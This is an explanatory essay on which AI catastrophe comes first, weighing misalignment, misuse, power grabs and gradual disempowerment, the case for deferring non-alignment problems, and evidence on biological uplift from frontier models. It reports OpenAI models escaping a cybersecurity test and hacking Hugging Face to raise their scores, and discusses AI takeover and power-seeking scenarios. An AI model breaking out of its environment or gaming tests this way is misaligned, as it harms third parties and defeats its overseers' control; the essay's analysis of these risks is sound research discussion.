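# Which AI catastrophe comes first: misalignment, misuse, power grabs or gradual disempowerment

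## Four kinds of AI catastrophe and what it means for one to come first

Many people who study advanced artificial intelligence think it could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about which kind would come first. Some expect AI systems with goals of their own to overpower humanity. Others worry more about a terrorist with an expert AI assistant, a leader who uses AI to seize a country, or economies and governments that gradually stop needing people and so stop serving them. Much AI safety research concerns alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One common view is that the other problems can wait until researchers solve alignment, because aligned and highly capable AI could then help with the rest. Whether they can wait depends partly on whether one of the other catastrophes could arrive before misaligned AI takes over.

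Leaving a problem for later in this way, known as deferral, works if the catastrophe doesn't happen before the helpful AI exists and that AI can then produce a remedy in time. The order of the risks therefore matters, though priorities also depend on other factors. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate may need work now even if the danger is distant, and an early danger may be far smaller than a later one. The debate over order goes back at least to April 2023, when *The Order of AI Risks Matters*, from the think tank FAI, named social destabilization and possible state collapse as the main risk from AI, ahead of any machine that turns on humanity. The essay *Alignment is not all you need* rejects deferral for three problems: races between developers, permanent dominance by whoever gets advanced AI first, and the loss of economic leverage when AI generates all wealth. It calls for solutions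 to all three before advanced AI arrives.

### Who or what drives the harm

Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories, sorts the dangers by who or what drives the harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, treat the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI as the adversary in misalignment. What they call structural risks have no adversary. The harm comes from incentives and culture among many people, organizations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. (They also describe mistakes, harm that an AI causes unknowingly, but set these aside because ordinary safety engineering already copes well with accidents.)

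Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and the AI does exactly what they want. In debates about catastrophe, the term mainly refers to mass harm through weapons or cyberattacks. For example, an amateur might ask a model how to acquire and release a dangerous pathogen, and the model might explain the steps.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get material that would raise their scores (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The immediate damage was limited. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard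 tasks". The catastrophic version is an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting for themselves gain lasting control of the world or of its leading state. Power-seeking figures heavily in the scenarios that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews. Resources and influence help a system achieve whatever goal it has, and people who can switch it off are an obstacle to that goal.

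In a power grab, a person or small group uses AI to take control illegitimately. For example, a president who loses an election could use armed drones built to obey only him to close the legislature, even if army officers refused to do it. Shah and colleagues argue more generally that the more real-world actions AI can automate, the less a bad actor depends on other people's help.

Power grabs don't fit well into the DeepMind scheme. Its definition of misuse requires that the user act against the developer's intent, so it would exclude a coup by the head of an AI company using the company's own model. The same paper lists entrenched dictatorship among structural risks. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, also put concentration of power under systemic risks, beside mass unemployment. But it makes sense to treat power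 grabs as a separate kind, because they call for different defenses. A coup has plotters, and the defenses against them (courts, divided command, limits on who may instruct a military AI) differ from those against gradual changes that nobody plans, and from those against terrorists, who want destruction rather than rule.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them, without anyone plotting to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that governments and markets have served people partly because they needed people's labor and judgment. For example, a state that relies on taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and represented, and that reason is much weaker if its revenue comes from taxes on AI profits instead. The paper argues that competition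 pushes companies and officials to replace people, because those who insist on keeping humans involved lose out to those who do not.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas can overlap and don't cover every risk. They give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory. Some critics doubt that misuse and misalignment can be told apart at all. The scheme is still useful because different drivers of risk call for different remedies. A developer can restrict a hostile user's access to dangerous abilities, but it needs better training and oversight to guard against a hostile AI. Structural risks call for norms and institutions that no developer can supply alone.

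### What solving alignment would solve

How much could wait until alignment is solved depends on what "alignment" means. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers the AI's motive but not its competence. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted and only got the facts wrong. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment.

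Under this definition, an intent-aligned AI tries to help its operator even if the operator wants to commit mass murder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) poses catastrophic risks, and argue that aligned AGI also creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse more likely, though techniques that don't are possible in principle. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this point to policy, arguing that aligning every frontier system would remove only one of several independent catastrophic risks.

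That conclusion is right for intent alignment, but it depends heavily on whose intent counts. Christiano defines alignment by the operator's intent, while DeepMind defines it by the developer's. A model that refuses a customer's request for a bioweapon recipe disobeys its operator but does what its developer intended. Alignment to a well-meaning developer would therefore prevent some misuse. It would not stop the developer's own leadership from misusing the model, and it gives weak protection once someone steals the model, because a little further training often removes the safeguards, as Shah and colleagues note. Shah and colleagues also expect better alignment techniques to help modestly with structural risks by making it easier to carry out whatever solutions society chooses. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to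 stop gradual disempowerment.

### Three senses of “first”

A risk can come first because it is the first to cause any harm, because AI becomes capable enough to cause that kind of catastrophe first, or because that catastrophe happens first. People who argue about the order often mean different things by "first".

AI has already done harm in several of these ways, but that is little evidence of which risk will be first to kill a million people. Fraudsters have used AI to impersonate people in scam calls, which is misuse. Shah and colleagues count biased loan decisions as misalignment, and by that standard misalignment has already hurt people too.

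A capability threshold is the level of AI ability at which a given catastrophe becomes a realistic possibility. For misuse, Shah and colleagues place it where access to a model would make someone significantly more able to cause severe harm than existing tools do. Developers test for it with dangerous capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that stand in for the harmful ones. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* relies on this sense of a threshold when it asserts that AI well short of AGI will be able to do meaningful harm in the wrong hands significantly before full AGI can do so through misalignment.

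Crossing a threshold only makes a catastrophe possible, so the first catastrophe to cross its threshold may not be the first to happen. Coaching an amateur through making a pathogen plausibly takes less ability than outmaneuvering the world's governments, so an engineered pandemic may well become possible before an AI takeover. But the pandemic also requires a person who wants to kill on that scale, gets past the model's safeguards and succeeds in the laboratory. Such people are rare, and the attempt might not come for decades. A misaligned AI that crosses its threshold later may already have the motive to take over, and could act within months. *Against racing to AGI* makes a related point about misuse, that a society may prevent it for years and then suffer it anyway when the technology, the institutions or the people involved change.

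Gradual disempowerment complicates the third sense because it may not happen on any particular date. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, such as an overt takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), with accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions add up and cross critical thresholds over time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of relative disempowerment in which people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. The point of no return could pass unnoticed during an economic boom. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions gradually wearing down society's resilience until a critical event triggers the catastrophe. If that event were a cyberattack, historians could reasonably disagree about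 which risk had come first.

### How large a catastrophe

Definitions of "catastrophe" vary widely. According to Booth's summary, state laws in California and New York require AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" only for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people) and from which humanity can recover. They call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Surveys of experts use other thresholds.

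Three scales matter most for comparing which risk comes first: a million deaths, permanent loss of human control, and extinction. A pathogen released by terrorists is a natural candidate to reach the first scale early, and it could do so without coming near the other two. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, but humanity survived and remained in control. People who disagree about whether misuse or misalignment will come first can therefore both be right, if one means a million deaths from misuse and the other means permanent loss of control from misalignment.

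The order changes again when the outcome is extinction rather than loss of control. Gradual disempowerment could deprive people of control before any AI is able to seize it by force, and then leave them alive and comfortable for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues think it could still end in extinction, since people without economic or political influence may eventually fail to secure land, energy and food. A hostile AI takeover that began later might kill everyone sooner. A successful power grab is hard to classify as loss of control, because a few humans keep control while everyone else loses it, perhaps for good. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe. But a power grab seems a less direct route to extinction, since the new rulers presumably want to live.

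The harm from guessing the order wrong also depends on the scale of the first catastrophe. Governments and researchers could still take up the work they had put off if the first catastrophe were a pandemic with a million deaths, but not if it were a permanent loss of control.

### Hazard rate, timeline and takeoff speed

A hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, provided it has not happened yet. Together with the date a catastrophe becomes possible, it determines when the catastrophe is likely to occur. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an AI-assisted pandemic becomes possible at the start of 2027 with a hazard rate of 1% a year, and an AI takeover becomes possible at the start of 2030 with a hazard rate of 20% a year. The pandemic has about a 3% chance of happening in the three years before a takeover is possible. From 2030 on, the takeover is twenty times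 as likely in any year, so it comes first in about 20 of every 21 remaining cases. The takeover therefore has about a 92% chance of coming first overall, even though the pandemic became possible three years earlier. If the pandemic's hazard rate were 10% a year instead, the two would be about equally likely to come first.

Real hazard rates would change over time. They may rise as capable models reach more people and fall as defenses improve. Shah and colleagues observe that defensive institutions take time to adapt to a new technology, which suggests that the years just after a threshold could be especially dangerous. They also propose using AI to strengthen defenses, for instance by rapidly patching software in critical infrastructure.

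A timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues found it plausible that by 2030 developers would build AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and so produces better AI researchers. Progress accelerates if making AI software 10% better raises the next round of AI-produced improvement by more than 10%, and slows down if the increase is smaller than 10%.

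A short timeline brings every threshold closer to the present, while a fast takeoff shortens the time between thresholds. In the example above, shortening the gap from three years to three months would cut the chance of the pandemic striking before takeover became possible from about 3% to about 0.25%. Grey and Segerie similarly contrast a long period of catastrophic but survivable risk with the sudden emergence of existential risk. A fast takeoff need not skip any levels of ability. Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to keep growing fairly smoothly relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them, even if both increase very quickly. AI could then pass the same thresholds in the same order, with very little time between them to notice a warning or build a defense.

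## The case for putting alignment first

The main argument for leaving the other dangers until later concerns the first superintelligent AI. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and earlier work on bioweapons, coups or the slow loss of human influence will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve those problems, and it will solve them far better than anyone could today. Early work on them achieves almost nothing in either case, so only alignment needs work now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) of the think tank Forethought, states roughly this argument in order to reject it. The paper describes the "all or nothing" view behind it as common among people who expect superintelligence.

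The essay *We're all in this together* takes almost exactly that view. It argues that the people building AI will die with everyone else if it kills everyone and will share in the utopia if it creates one, and that those are "pretty much the only two attractors" (outcomes toward which events tend). If that is right, rivals have hardly any reason to fight over who builds superintelligence, because the winner ends up no better off than anyone else.

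The dilemma is persuasive partly because waiting for better tools is often sensible. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find drugs much faster, a chemist who searches for them today mainly helps the patients who fall ill before that AI arrives. The same could be true of research on treaties or biosecurity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, its research effort could keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while the world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. They think this would compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. A few years of human work on policy would add very little by comparison.

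### Why it might not matter who builds superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put alignment ahead of any question about who controls AI. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, published on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that responsible developers should build superintelligence before irresponsible ones do. They argue that modern methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. People normally solve such problems by trial and error, but they say one failure with superintelligence would kill everyone. They compare AI engineers unfavorably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded even though it was well understood and the operators had careful safety manuals. They conclude that a builder's good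 intentions make no difference to the outcome, because an AI does not get its preferences from whoever happens to build it.

Soares gave the technical reasoning in *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023). He thinks getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all is a larger part of the problem than choosing the goal. He expects the first such minds to have many conflicting tendencies and no single place where a developer could insert an objective. Their eventual behavior would depend on how they resolved those conflicts as they reflected on themselves. By the time a mind was fully superintelligent, it would probably act as if it had one clear goal, but it would no longer let anyone change that goal. Soares illustrates the difficulty with an AI whose only purpose is to make diamonds. The challenge is to get a mind that cleanly pursues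 diamonds and keeps doing so after it has thought about its own motives. He thinks people miss this point when they propose training that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts.

If he is right, a dictator and a democracy would get the same result from building superintelligence, because neither could give it their values. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a related point in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He said that if only a few companies led the field, and each ran a million copies of its best one to three models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. In his view, nobody currently chooses the values of those minds, because alignment is unsolved.

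Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim than the dilemma requires. They think almost nobody who builds superintelligence with current methods will end up with an aligned one. Someone who thinks alignment has an even chance of success can still accept the dilemma, but must trust aligned AI to deal with everything else, which Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need to do.

### Three assumptions behind deferral

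People who are more optimistic about alignment can defer the other problems only if nothing irreversible happens before superintelligence arrives, no opportunity to deal with those problems is lost in the meantime, and whoever controls an aligned superintelligence uses it to work on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

Some problems will probably arrive before any AI can handle them. A group could use AI well short of superintelligence to take complete control of a country or an AI company and entrench itself. A later superintelligence would not fix this, because it would answer to the same group. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AIs need less ability to help people who already have some power than to take over on their own. They also worry that advertisers and propagandists, who have strong reasons to use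 AI for persuasion, could damage society's ability to reason before other AI can repair it. People might also respond to a flood of persuasive AI by distrusting everything AI tells them, including good advice about the problems they had put off.

But an early disaster that humanity can recover from, such as a pandemic that kills a million people, doesn't remove the dilemma. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-run future could keep working on alignment and leave biosecurity to others. Most people and governments also care about the deaths themselves, so few of them should reason this way. An entrenched dictatorship is a more serious problem for the argument, even for someone who cares only about the long-run future, because the people who wanted superintelligence to restore their freedom would have no say in how the dictator used it.

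This leads to the assumption that whoever controls an aligned superintelligence will use it well. The essay *Extreme power concentration* points out that solving alignment would give immense power to whoever controls the AI. People close to Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. MIRI's Malo Bourgon said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* in May 2026 that someone who really had superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else.

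Opinions differ on what a person who controlled artificial superintelligence (ASI) would do with it. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is guardedly optimistic, arguing that people tend to become better under good circumstances and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances anyone could have. No ruler has ever been that secure or well informed, so history can't settle the question. But the absolute rulers of the past give little reason for confidence, and the harm could be permanent if the optimism is wrong.

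Well-meaning leaders might also fail to use the help. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology, even when they could listen to impartial experts. Officials might treat a superintelligent adviser the same way and follow only the advice they liked. The adviser's character would also matter, since developers could build one that flatters politicians or one that questions their plans. Access can also be a problem. In 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best models available to the public. A reply to *We're all in this together* argues that solving alignment would probably not lead to a good outcome, because humanity's ways of making decisions are too dysfunctional. It favors gradually enhancing human intelligence instead.

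The dilemma also assumes there would be only one superintelligence. An article in *Persuasion* points out that even if one scientist solved alignment, another company or country could rush ahead and build a system that kills everyone. To prevent this, every capable developer would have to adopt the solution, or someone would have to stop the ones that did not. An aligned superintelligence might be able to stop them, but its owner would then be policing the world's AI research, which could give that company or government lasting power over everyone else.

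### Opportunities that close early

The remaining assumption is that people lose nothing by waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will become urgent only late in an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI capabilities grow extremely fast), but that people can influence them only now. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons, for example, which could affect how large their drone armies become. In March 2025 they also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so rules that governments agree now could still apply after superintelligence arrives. These rules matter because a country with a temporary technological lead could claim resources beyond Earth and become permanently dominant without attacking anyone.

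Other work has to start early because institutions are slow. A superintelligence could draft a treaty almost instantly, but governments would still need to negotiate and ratify it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Faster science would not have shortened that wait. They compare how a tenfold acceleration of technology would feel to human decision-makers with the past century's inventions arriving on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

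Defenders of deferral can reasonably reply that if an aligned superintelligence could keep the world stable, people could take fifty years over their treaties and lose very little. That works only if whoever controls the AI is willing to wait and lets others take part in the decisions, so the most important delays are those that affect who will be in control. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years, and replacing them can take months or longer. Those in office when superintelligence arrives will probably have gained their positions before most voters or shareholders were thinking about it.

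Employees could lose their leverage even sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers could form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. That threat would put pressure on AI companies today because they need the researchers' labor, but once AI automates AI research, companies could let them leave.

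### A bargain before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a veil of ignorance. In their example, the United States and China agree that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept, they argue, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having it all.

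A guaranteed 20% of the world and a 20% chance of all of it give a country the same share on average. The country prefers the guarantee only if each additional share is worth less to it than the one before. That seems plausible, because the first fifth of a vastly richer world could make a country safe and prosperous, while the last fifth would add comparatively little.

To illustrate how much room this leaves for a deal, suppose that each country values a share of the world's power and resources at the square root of that share, so that owning everything is worth 1. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. The weaker country would accept any guarantee above 4%, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. If the stronger country has an 80% chance of winning, it would accept anything above 64%. These minimums total 68%, which leaves 32% to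 bargain over. A split of 20% and 80% would leave both countries better off than racing.

Once one country has won, it is certain to have 100% of what was at stake and would accept nothing less. The loser has nothing to offer in return, so a deal is no longer possible.

The result depends on how leaders value power. For ordinary wealth, the square-root formula probably understates people's caution. US federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, assumes considerably stronger risk aversion. But a leader who mainly wants supremacy may care most about the last fifth. If both leaders valued a share at its square, the weaker country would demand about 45% and the stronger about 89%, so no division could satisfy both.

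If the race is dangerous, a deal becomes easier to reach. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to superintelligence would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. Suppose there were a 25% chance that the race ruined both countries. Even leaders who valued every share of power equally could then expect only 15% and 60% of the power from racing, so cooperating would give them another 25% to divide.

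Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. A country with superintelligence could break its promise, and its rival could do nothing about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it is very hard to make such commitments credible, and hope that AI could help. They suggest that treaties would be easier if each country could verify that the other's AI follows a published specification of how it should behave. The two sides might then write their agreement into the specification, so that the winner's AI would refuse to help break it. But getting an AI to follow its specification reliably is a large part of the alignment problem. The countries would have to make the bargain before superintelligence, and they would need progress on alignment to make it binding.

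A similar bargain within one country looks more practical. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who stands to gain such power from AI, those people will resist any restriction. Existing courts, legislators and security forces would at least support an early law, and could start enforcing it before anyone had overwhelming power.

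### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some preparation can wait. They think that nanotechnology, and technology for reshaping what people want, will probably come late in an intelligence explosion, so early work on them has limited value. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these technologies, in case they affect other problems. Some problems can also be postponed. For example, countries could agree to temporarily ban sending settlement probes beyond the solar system, which would give them time to consult a superintelligence about how to govern space.

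Apart from AI takeover, each of the main dangers in this debate fails at least one of their tests for deferral. Highly destructive technologies, including the weapons that make misuse catastrophic, may arrive before superintelligence can help defend against them. Power may also become concentrated early, and the chance to prevent this may be lost early. They list gradual disempowerment among the results of new competitive pressures, a problem where some chances to act may disappear before help arrives. They don't show that the chance to prevent gradual disempowerment will be lost, and this is the least developed part of their case.

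They also propose preparing now so that AI's help is more useful later. For example, people could collect the data AI would need to work on a particular problem, or remove the rules that keep governments from using it. They argue that when technology is moving so fast, getting good AI advice a few months earlier could mean having it before a crisis instead of after.

### If nobody can align superintelligence

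Most of these preparations help only if people are still in charge after superintelligence arrives. For example, a treaty that gives China 20% of the benefits of superintelligence is worthless if superintelligence kills everyone in both countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI takeover as one challenge among many and do not try to show that anyone can align a superintelligence. From Yudkowsky and Soares's point of view, this leaves out the most important question.

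The strength of this case depends on how likely alignment is to fail. According to a *Lawfare* review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticizes one of the book's central arguments. He thinks developers might be able to control the motives and options of increasingly powerful AIs well enough to use their labor safely. However, the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are strong evidence that current methods sometimes produce AIs that act against their developers' intentions. Those models were trying to get better test scores, though, so their behavior is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence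 would escape every attempt to steer it.

Other work keeps some value even for someone very pessimistic about alignment. Suppose superintelligence is certain to come, and a pessimist thinks it has a 90% chance of taking over while an optimist thinks the chance is 10%. A measure that helps only if people remain in control has a 10% chance of being useful by the pessimist's estimate and a 90% chance by the optimist's, so the pessimist should value it at a ninth of what the optimist does. That is a large reduction, but a measure that takes few resources could still be worth taking against a likely power grab. The reduction is also smaller for measures against disasters that could strike before superintelligence, because those measures would save lives in the meantime whatever happened later.

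Yudkowsky and Soares write that the default outcome is lethal, but that people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence. They do not conclude that everyone should do alignment research and wait. If people do prevent superintelligence, the case for deferring the other problems fails, because the AI that was supposed to solve them never arrives. Terrorists could still get help from existing models, leaders could build surveillance systems and robot armies, and companies could replace their workers. People would have to deal with all of this themselves, perhaps for decades.

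A ban would also take years of preparation. *Persuasion* argues that countries could monitor and enforce one, because making advanced AI is a large industrial process and almost all of the most advanced chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan. Countries would still have to negotiate an agreement and build a system of inspections before anyone came close to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need governments to act early as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse do.

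The alignment-first argument is right that failure on alignment could cancel the benefits of success on everything else, and that no other problem on the list affects the others quite as much. This is a strong reason to put a great deal of effort into alignment, but not a good reason to leave power grabs until later, because a successful one could decide whom an aligned superintelligence obeys. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for acting early is strongest for power grabs, and it requires only a modest chance that alignment succeeds. Their hopes for a bargain between great powers are much less secure, since the agreement would probably require reliable alignment to hold once one side wins.

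## The case that misuse becomes catastrophic first

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, argues that AI too weak to overpower anyone can still help people who want to do harm. It therefore doubts that humanity will reach superintelligence in reasonable shape, which the argument for putting alignment first assumes. Its author expects a very capable but not quite superhuman system before AGI, and thinks the greatest danger lies in what people deliberately do with that system.

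The argument starts from how AI spreads. Each year research groups build more powerful systems, which are at first theirs alone but soon available to everyone. The essay uses image generators as an example. OpenAI blocked DALL-E users from making pornography or pictures of famous people. When anyone could download a similar model, Stable Diffusion, those were among the first things people made with it. The author expects the same to happen with more dangerous abilities. Unless AI goes from harmless to superhuman almost at once, there will be a period when many people have a system that could help them do serious damage, and some of them will try.

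The essay also claims that preventing misuse would nearly solve misalignment, because an AI that refuses to do harm even when a cunning adversary orders it to should also avoid harm that nobody asked for. A commenter objected that preventing misuse is the harder problem, since it requires first controlling the AI so that it does no harm for reasons of its own, and then also keeping people with bad intentions from directing it. The author was inclined to agree for an AGI that appeared ready to use, and relied instead on the claim about timing, which is the stronger part of the essay. In practice, developers can prevent some misuse without solving alignment, for example by checking who their customers are.

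### What the 15% estimate assumes

The essay responded to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI at 15% if AGI arrives by 2070. The author argues that this figure makes sense only if it also assumes that humanity survives people deliberately using weaker AI to cause harm.

In the discussion below the essay, the author put the unconditional risk from misalignment well below 5%, for several reasons. Humanity may not survive misuse. Work on misuse may make alignment easier. AGI may also not arrive by 2070 if misuse proves so hard to prevent that AI research slows or stops, as research on nuclear and biological weapons slowed under international restrictions.

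To lower the risk from 15% to below 5%, these three discounts must together remove more than two-thirds of it. If they were equal, each would have to remove about 31% of the remaining risk, because 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.33. That means roughly a 31% chance that misuse ends civilization before AGI, a 31% chance that research otherwise stops for decades, and a 31% cut in the remaining misalignment risk. The author gives no figures for the separate discounts. With smaller discounts, such as a 10% chance of a civilization-ending attack, a 20% chance of a long halt and a 25% benefit to alignment, the risk falls only to about 8%.

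Two of the discounts also don't apply to the Future Fund's 15%, which is the chance of a misalignment catastrophe if somebody builds AGI. Futures in which an attack or a ban prevents AGI reduce the overall chance of such a catastrophe but don't affect the 15%. Only the discount for the benefit to alignment could change that figure. A low overall chance would not by itself show that misuse is the larger danger. For example, a treaty that delayed AGI until 2080 would sharply reduce the risk from misalignment before 2070 even if nobody had died from misuse.

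### Whether an early disaster has to be existential

The main objection to the essay is that an early disaster removes the later risk only if the disaster is existential. An attack that killed a million people would be among the worst events in history, but AI laboratories would probably reopen, and their models might still be misaligned. The commenter who raised this objection did not think AI short of superintelligence could do existential harm.

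The author replied by imagining someone who tells each new model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. A model with those instructions should become an existential danger at least somewhat sooner than a model that goes wrong despite innocent instructions. The commenter answered that the two dates would be extremely close together, so preventing this kind of misuse would give researchers little extra time to work on alignment. That seems right, since an AI needs about the same abilities to destroy humanity whether or not somebody asked it to. The kinds of misuse that could come years earlier require less ability, and humanity would probably survive most of them.

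A better reply is that a smaller disaster can leave people unable to handle the next one. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses "decay" for futures in which crises weaken society without a single decisive war or takeover. In one scenario, hackers working with a hostile state release a computer virus against an enemy's financial system. The virus spreads through interconnected AI systems into healthcare and defense, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services. The economy collapses and political unrest follows. A government in that position could hardly supervise AI laboratories or negotiate a treaty on superintelligence.

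Martin rates decay as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because it has no obvious path to existential catastrophe. The exception is the spread of cheap and very destructive weapons, which could leave civilization permanently vulnerable to small groups. These ratings are first impressions, and Martin considers war between states a bigger threat than decay. The reply therefore only partly supports the essay. It gives people who worry mainly about misalignment a reason to prevent large attacks, but it doesn't show that such attacks would usually ruin humanity's chances of a good outcome with AGI. Some attacks might instead frighten governments into acting sooner.

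Martin considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the most dangerous near-term uses of AI, because AI can contribute to them mainly through software, they can do great damage, and the technology spreads easily. By late 2026 there was enough evidence on both to check how far the essay's prediction had come true.

### Which biological thresholds AI has reached

Anthropic tests its Claude models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. A model reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could rely on it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the project would otherwise need.

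Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This is more a precaution than a finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose full biological abilities are available only to vetted users, states that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. The company assumes that its recent models do and protects them accordingly. With those protections, it considers the remaining catastrophic risk low, "but still not negligible".

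The tests of Mythos 5.1 show why the company is unsure. The model scored 58% on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 22%. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with its help gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. But it also made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors. The errors are therefore a real obstacle for novices, who are the least able to notice them even though they need the most help.

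AI models seem closer to crossing the CB-2 threshold than they did before. Anthropic decided that the earlier Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two exercises in which people had 16 hours to solve a difficult scientific problem with the model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misidentified minor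 variations on existing work as new ideas.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company does not say what score would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Both criticisms seem fair. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the company's judgments on CB-2 depend on tests that take a lot of human work. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, which left little time to repeat such tests thoroughly.

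### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

A model can answer virology questions better than experts and still be of little use to someone who has never held a pipette. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants received safety training but no other instruction. The tasks used harmless materials but required many of the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

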